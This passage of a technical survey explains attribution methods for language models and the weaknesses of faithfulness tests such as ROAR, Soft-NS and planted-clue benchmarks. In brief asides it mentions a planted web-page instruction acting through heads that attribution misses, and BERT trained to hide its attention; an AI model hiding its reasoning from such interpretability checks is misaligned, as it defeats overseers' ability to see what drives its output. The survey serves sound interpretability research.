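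Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three sets of questions, using 400 examples from each. On both top-5 drop and LDS, AT2 did better than averaged attention and the size of the gradient with respect to each token's embedding. Its results were comparable to ContextCite's when ContextCite used a substantial number of deletions. The paper charts the scores without printing their values, so the margins are hard to quote. The LDS suits AT2 for the same reason it suits ContextCite.

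The improvement over averaged attention was especially clear for Phi-3.5-mini. Its large coefficients are mostly in the middle layers, while Llama's are spread over the whole network. This may partly explain why a plain average works for some models and not others, because in Phi it would include many layers that are of little use for estimating influence.

AT2 did about as well with coefficients learned from Dolly 15k, a general instruction dataset, as with coefficients learned from the task it was tested on. Coefficients learned with single tokens as sources also worked for whole sentences. Each model needs its own coefficients, since heads in different models don't correspond to each other.

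### Reasoning text and shorter prompts

In another experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues traced the final answers of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B to the reasoning it had written beforehand. They trained AT2 on a general set of exam-style problems and tested it on questions about passages and on survey questions about world affairs. AT2 again did better than averaged attention and gradients.

One survey question asks how important it is for a country's future that Copts and other religious minorities can practise their religion freely. The answer mentions "social harmony, economic diversity, and political stability". The same words occur twice in the reasoning, and AT2 gave high scores to parts of both passages. Leave-one-out might have given low scores to both. But AT2 treats the reasoning as fixed text, so it doesn't include the prompt's indirect influence on the answer through the reasoning, which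 would require a method like CAGE.

AT2 can also improve answers. HotpotQA mixes the two passages that a question requires with several irrelevant ones, which make the model less accurate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and had the model answer again. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than choosing passages by averaged attention or by ContextCite with 32 deletions. They had trained this version of AT2 on HotpotQA, so the gain might be smaller on an unfamiliar task.

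### What the coefficients leave out

AT2 learns which heads usually matter, but it only partly solves the problem of "21" and "27". If the answer is one token, the attention weights and learned coefficients are the same for both numbers, so the attribution scores are too. In longer answers the scores can differ, because once the model has written "21", the attention at later positions can depend on it. Gradients and LRP don't have this limitation, since they start from the model's score for a particular token.

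The size of an AT2 score also has no fixed meaning. The training rewards correlation within each example, and correlation stays the same if we multiply all the predictions by 10. So the scores can rank the sentences of one document, but the training doesn't make them small when the model answered from memory instead of the document. To find out whether the document mattered, a user still has to remove it and check whether the answer changes.

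A more general objection is that AT2 predicts influence from attention without showing that attention caused it. Two heads might always attend to the same words, even though one passes on the information that determines the answer and later layers don't use the output of the other. Because their attention patterns are the same, training may give either head a high coefficient. A high coefficient therefore doesn't show that a head affects the answer. Testing that would require switching the head off and seeing whether the answer changes.

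AT2 can still find influential sources, because it learns to predict the measured effects of deletion, and a head that reliably attends to influential words helps with this even if it does nothing with them. But the relation between a head's attention and influence could break down on new kinds of text. For example, a planted instruction in a web page might act through heads that hardly matter in ordinary questions and summaries, and which therefore have coefficients near zero. Further training of the model could also change what its heads do, as Pruthi and colleagues showed by training BERT to hide its attention. Coefficients learned before such a change might no longer be valid, and checking them would require new deletions.

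## How far validation tests can be trusted

Most of the evidence for the methods described so far comes from tests that remove text and record how the output changes. These tests have errors of their own, some large enough to change which method comes out best.

### What convinces people and what drives the model

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what drove the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve people's opinions of the explanations. If people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they wouldn't need an explanation, so their opinions can only measure plausibility. Labels that mark the correct evidence have a similar weakness, because they record what the model should have used.

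Explanations can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights are unrelated to what the model used.

O'Neill and colleagues mixed up the two properties when they built their attribution product. To decide which layers' attention to show, they had a team of doctors compare layers in blind A/B tests and choose those with the most "intuitive agreement". Layers from about the middle of the network to shortly before the end did best. O'Neill and colleagues then averaged the attention of all heads in layers 38 to 56 of Qwen2.5-32B and called this average the ground truth, while admitting that the choice was not entirely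 principled. They scored smaller models by how closely their attention matched the average, and found that the 7B and 14B versions came quite close.

The blind comparison is decent evidence that doctors find these attention maps sensible. The second step shows that a cheaper model can produce similar maps. But suppose the maps highlight the sentence a doctor would pick, while the clinical note actually depends on a different one. The doctors would approve of the map and the smaller model would reproduce it, so neither step would catch the error. To catch it, someone has to delete the highlighted sentence and see whether the note changes. (O'Neill and colleagues also found that single layers between 38 and 56 match the average well, but each of them is one of the 19 layers in that average.)

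### Inputs unlike anything in training

Removal tests don't need human judgment, but they often produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. The output may then change because the input is unusual, regardless of what was removed.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier that correctly labels 76.68% of ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on photographs altered in the same way, its accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed, and most of the original fall came from showing the network a kind of image it had not been trained on.

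ROAR (Remove And Retrain) tests an attribution method by removing the pixels it scores highest from every training and test image, training a new network from scratch, and measuring that network's accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the method is rated. Plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only methods that combined many noisy gradient estimates, by squaring them or taking their variance, clearly beat random choice.

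Retraining has a serious drawback for measuring influence, because it tests a different network from the one that produced the scores. Hooker and colleagues illustrate ROAR with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features are informative about the label, while all 16 share some random noise. They deliberately ranked the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features. With ROAR, it stayed level until they began removing the informative ones, which they count as a success for the method.

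A model can depend on a feature that contains no information about the label. Suppose that $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, where $z$ determines the label and $\eta$ is noise. A good model computes $x_1 - x_2 = z$. Although $x_2$ alone is useless for predicting the label, removing it puts the noise back into the model's output. $x_2$ therefore influences the output in the sense used here, and the fitted model in the artificial test probably used some of its uninformative features in the same way. ROAR tests whether the remaining data are enough to learn the task, not which features the original model used.

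ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed region. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph at random, without using a model to choose the pixels. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps of several methods, which makes the highest-scoring pixels clump together but cannot add information about the model. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. ROAR may well have a similar bias on text, since a reader can often guess scattered missing words from their neighbours but can't guess a whole missing sentence.

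*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) changed ROAR for text classifiers to recalculate the scores after each round of removal. This helps when the input contains the same fact twice, because the second copy becomes important once the first is removed. The paper tested four methods on eight datasets and found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. Retraining a large language model for every attribution method would be far too expensive, so researchers studying these models mostly have to choose among the first three options below.

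| Way of removing a source | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Cuts the source out | The remaining text may be ungrammatical, and later tokens move to new positions. |
| Masking | Puts a placeholder in its place or blocks attention to it | The model may have seen few placeholders or none in training. |
| Replacement | Puts other text of the same kind in its place | The effect depends on the replacement. |
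| Retraining | Trains a new model on texts with the same parts missing | The result describes the new model. |

Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves natural-looking text, so sentence-level tests are probably less exposed to this problem than tests that remove single words. Replacing words instead of deleting them can keep the text natural even in single-word tests, but replacement is noisy, as the test of RIFT showed.

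The order of token removal can also change which method looks more faithful. You and colleagues compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on single sentences from film reviews. When they removed the highest-scoring tokens first, where a lower model output is better, AttnLRP did better, with an average output of 0.05 against 0.22 for CP-LRP. When they removed the lowest-scoring tokens first, where a higher output is better, CP-LRP did better, with 1.00 against 0.88. CP-LRP also agreed much better with leave-one-out scores.

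### Comparing methods with the same amount of text

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports a different fault in two measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Both were meant to be gentler than removing a fixed set of tokens. They treat each attribution score, between 0 and 1, as a probability. In Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying, and the output should change little. In Soft-NC, the same token has an 80% chance of being zeroed out, and the output should change a lot.

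A method can do well on both Soft-NS and Soft-NC just by giving higher scores to everything, because higher scores keep more of the text in Soft-NS and remove more of it in Soft-NC. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a Soft-NS of 0.132, while four gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21 words and got 0.086 to 0.089. Pramanik and colleagues used uncorrected Soft-NC to report HETA's very large lead, so part of that lead may come from the size of HETA's scores.

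Huang and Chan's correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the $m$ tokens equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, the scores 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04 average 0.30. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.50. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but every method now keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. After the correction, random scores had the lowest average Soft-NS for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

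The same paper also introduces an attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which weights each token's value vector by a gradient and a softened version of the attention weight. Grad-ELLM had the highest average corrected Soft-NC for both models, 0.919 for Llama and 0.520 for Mistral. The Llama result depends on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Values on BoolQ run from about 1.6 to 2.4, while those on the other four datasets are all below 1. Averaged over those four, Value Zeroing is first at 0.57 and Grad-ELLM is fourth at 0.55. For Mistral, random scores reached 0.499, ahead of two gradient methods, so the corrected measure still barely separates a good method from a random one.

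Huang and Chan ran other tests as well. In one variant, they kept the attention weights from the original text, so that zeroing a token could not change where the model attends. In another pair of tests, they deleted tokens in order of their scores, or added them back in that order, and recorded how often the predicted class changed. The table covers Llama-3.1-8B and ranks nine sets of scores, one of them random. (DeepLIFT sends differences from a reference input backwards through the network.)

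| Test | Best method | Rank of Grad-ELLM |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected Soft-NC | Grad-ELLM | 1 |
| Corrected Soft-NS | DeepLIFT | 7 |
| Corrected Soft-NC, original attention weights | Value Zeroing | 7 |
| Corrected Soft-NS, original attention weights | DeepLIFT | 7 |
| Deleting tokens | Value Zeroing | 2 or 3, depending on the version |
| Adding tokens back | DeepLIFT | 7 |

Anyone who uses these measures should apply the correction, because it removes a bias. But as Huang and Chan acknowledge, the altered inputs are still unnatural, because the model receives a text with some of its embeddings set to zero.

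### Faithfulness as agreement plus validity

The problem of unnatural inputs is built into a definition from August 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness for a particular model and a stated set of interventions, such as masking any one token. The first condition, agreement, is that the attribution scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a stated tolerance $\xi$:

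$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta$ is the measured change in the output's score and $\hat\Delta$ is the change the attribution implies. The second condition, validity, is that the model's training covered inputs altered in this way.

The definition is more useful than a general demand for faithfulness because it names the interventions. Leave-one-out scores perfectly match the effects of removing single sentences, since they are those measured effects. But they wrongly predict that removing two duplicate sentences together will have no effect, so they are no longer faithful once the interventions include joint removals.

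To satisfy validity, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues change the training. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to reconstruct texts in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, is masked, so masked tokens are normal input for it. Its average benchmark results are within roughly 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so this training doesn't seem to ruin performance.

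Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, had earlier tried the idea on RoBERTa classifiers. Such models are typically pretrained with 12% or 15% of tokens masked, whereas a removal test may mask all of them, so Madsen et al. left half of each fine-tuning batch untouched and masked the other half at random rates. Because random masking need not cover the patterns that an attribution method produces, they also ran a statistical test on the model's internal vectors to check whether texts masked in order of attribution score produced unusual vectors. A good result shows only that the test found no difference, and doesn't prove that the texts resemble those used in training. Attribution methods that use masking were consistently more faithful on models fine-tuned this way.

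A model that has learned to fill in masks may guess a masked word from the context. If it can guess "21" from another sentence, masking "21" will have little effect. That is a sensible measurement of how much the model needs the token, but it may differ from the effect of deleting the passage. Making masks familiar also requires training or fine-tuning the model, so it can't validate attributions for a model that someone else has already trained without masks.

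### Planting the answer

Another approach is to build a model whose relevant evidence is known. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues added artificial clues to text classification datasets. In one version, they inserted two new tokens into some film reviews and set the label by which token came first, regardless of what the review said. They also inserted single tokens into some ordinary reviews without changing the label, so that one token alone did not predict it.

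They then checked that the model had learned the clue. Models trained on the mixed data got nearly 100% of the artificial examples right, while models trained only on the original reviews got 50%. The two tokens must therefore have determined the predictions, and a faithful method should rank them above all other tokens. The table shows the share of the two highest-scoring tokens in short film reviews that belonged to the planted pair.

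| Attribution method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times embedding | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| LIME, with an unknown-word token as placeholder | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The method that did best on the LSTM was among the worst on BERT, and the one that did worst on the LSTM was perfect on BERT. A method's success on one kind of model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

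The choice of placeholder also changed the results. In a version where a clue counted only if a second token was present, LIME found 88% of the planted tokens in BERT when the placeholder was the unknown-word token and 62% when it was the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect the gap arose because fine-tuning had included the unknown-word token but not the mask. For integrated gradients, the better starting point differed between datasets. With a single planted token, the mask scored 0.99 on long reviews and padding tokens scored 0.28, but on short reviews the mask scored 0.71 and padding scored 0.79.

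Planted clues provide a better right answer to test against than human labels do, because researchers can verify that the model depends on them. But a clue that decides the label by itself is much easier to find than evidence spread over several sentences. The figures also come from a single training run per model, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. Planted instructions, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to test ContextCite, serve the same purpose for language models, because the attack succeeds only if the model follows them.

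### Random weights and agreement between methods

Some checks can rule out a method without showing what the model used. Adebayo and colleagues proposed such checks in 2018, and Hooker and colleagues describe them as measuring how much an attribution changes when the model's weights or training labels are randomised. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method gives it much the same scores as the trained network, those scores can't depend on anything learned in training.

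Cosine similarity between a source and an output automatically fails this check because the calculation doesn't involve the model that wrote the output. Attention flow would probably fail it in models with a causal mask, because the mask makes its scores mostly follow token order, and randomizing the weights doesn't change the mask. Passing the check is weak evidence, since a method could depend heavily on the trained weights and still rank the sources wrongly.

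Researchers also treat agreement between methods as evidence that both are right, but two methods can agree because they share a mistake. Rollout and attention flow both tend to favour early tokens, so in a long prompt they might agree well while both miss the sentence that mattered. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar point out that such comparisons assume the methods are faithful, which is what the comparison was supposed to establish. Disagreement is a little more informative, because if two methods meant to measure the same thing rank the sources differently, at least one is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which.

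### A theorem about what scores can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that satisfying two popular mathematical principles, completeness and linearity, is not enough for a method to avoid these problems. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. Linearity requires that, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, satisfy both.

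A model with one feature shows the problem. Let the feature be 1 and the baseline 0, so completeness forces the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$. Now compare three models:

- The first rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- The second rises to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1.
- The third rises to 1 at the halfway point and then stays flat.

All three models get a score of 1, but slightly increasing the feature raises the first model's output, lowers the second's and doesn't change the third's.

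The theorem extends this to many features. It applies to a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide which of two behaviours the model shows near the input, such as rising or falling. If the user needs a guarantee for every model in the class, the rates of correct answers for the two behaviours can't add up to more than 1, which a coin toss achieves. The theorem requires that the class contain the necessary piecewise linear functions and that the baseline include values away from the input. Neural networks usually meet these conditions.

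The result is narrower than its title suggests. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes, and the problem doesn't arise in linear models. The proof also assumes that features can take a continuous range of values, or at least more than a few, whereas a sentence can only be present in the prompt or missing. Even so, sentences with equal Shapley values can have very different effects when deleted, as with the duplicate sentences.

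Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing when used to tell whether a feature should go up or down to raise the output. Simpler local methods could do better on tables of numbers, but no method was much better than guessing on images. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. A reader could test whether the answer depends on the fifth sentence of the football report by deleting that sentence, querying the model again and comparing the answers.

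*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on there being equally good models that use different features, so a ranking that stays the same for all of them must be wrong about some of those models. The result matters less for explaining one particular model.

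Jacovi and Goldberg argue that perfect faithfulness is unattainable. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and a determined critic can always find an input where it fails. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. On that view, a counterexample is a reason to ask how often the failure occurs.

### Training and scoring on the same removals

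A method can also score well because its designers built it around the test. For example, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar include a procedure that searches directly for the masking order that makes the model perform worst, and then measure faithfulness by masking tokens in that order. A high score shows that the search worked, but it doesn't show how the same ranking would do on a different test.

Grad-ELLM has a subtler version of the problem. The method can combine the scores of 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers, and Huang and Chan chose the number separately for each model and dataset, using the same corrected measures they report as results. They ran nearly all the rival methods with default settings. Even if the five options differed only by random noise, the best would still score about 1.2 standard deviations above the average.

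ContextCite and AT2 learn from random deletions, and the linear datamodeling score also tests them on random deletions. This is legitimate if the user wants to know the effects of deletion and the test uses deletions that were not used for fitting. But the fitting and the test can share an error. If masking the first token disturbs a model because the token is an attention sink, a method fitted to masked texts would learn to give that token a high score, and a test that masks tokens would confirm it. Replacing the first word with a different one would show that its content hardly mattered. A stricter test would fit the method with one kind of change, such as masking tokens, and score it with another, such as replacing sentences.

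### What a convincing test needs

Repeating each intervention shows how much of a poor result is due to noise. If two measurements of the same effects have a correlation of $r$ and their errors are independent, even a perfect prediction of the true effects would have a correlation with their average of only

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

For the values of 0.59 to 0.71 in the test of RIFT, the formula gives a ceiling of roughly 0.86 to 0.91. The formula is for ordinary correlation, so it is approximate for ranks. Without the second replacement, nobody could tell whether a score of 0.6 reflected a bad method or a bad measurement. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting for the same reason.

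The test also needs simple baselines that don't use the model. One should rank tokens by position alone, because the relevant text often sits in a predictable place, as it did in Jin and colleagues' prompts with two lookups. Another should remove random text of the same length and shape as the method's selection. Otherwise, a method that selects whole sentences may beat one that selects scattered words for the same reason that blurred maps did well in ROAR.

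Testing on held-out prompts guards against settings that suit only the examples used to choose them. For example, Grad-ELLM's number of layers could have been chosen on one set of reviews and its score measured on another. If a method learns from deletions, some held-out prompts should come from a different task, because a head that tracks influence in news summaries may not do so in contracts.

Finally, researchers should decide what counts as success before they see the results, as Jin and colleagues did when they tested RIFT on new prompts. The six tests of Llama-3.1-8B above had three different winners, so a researcher who picked a test afterwards could have declared any of the three the most faithful.
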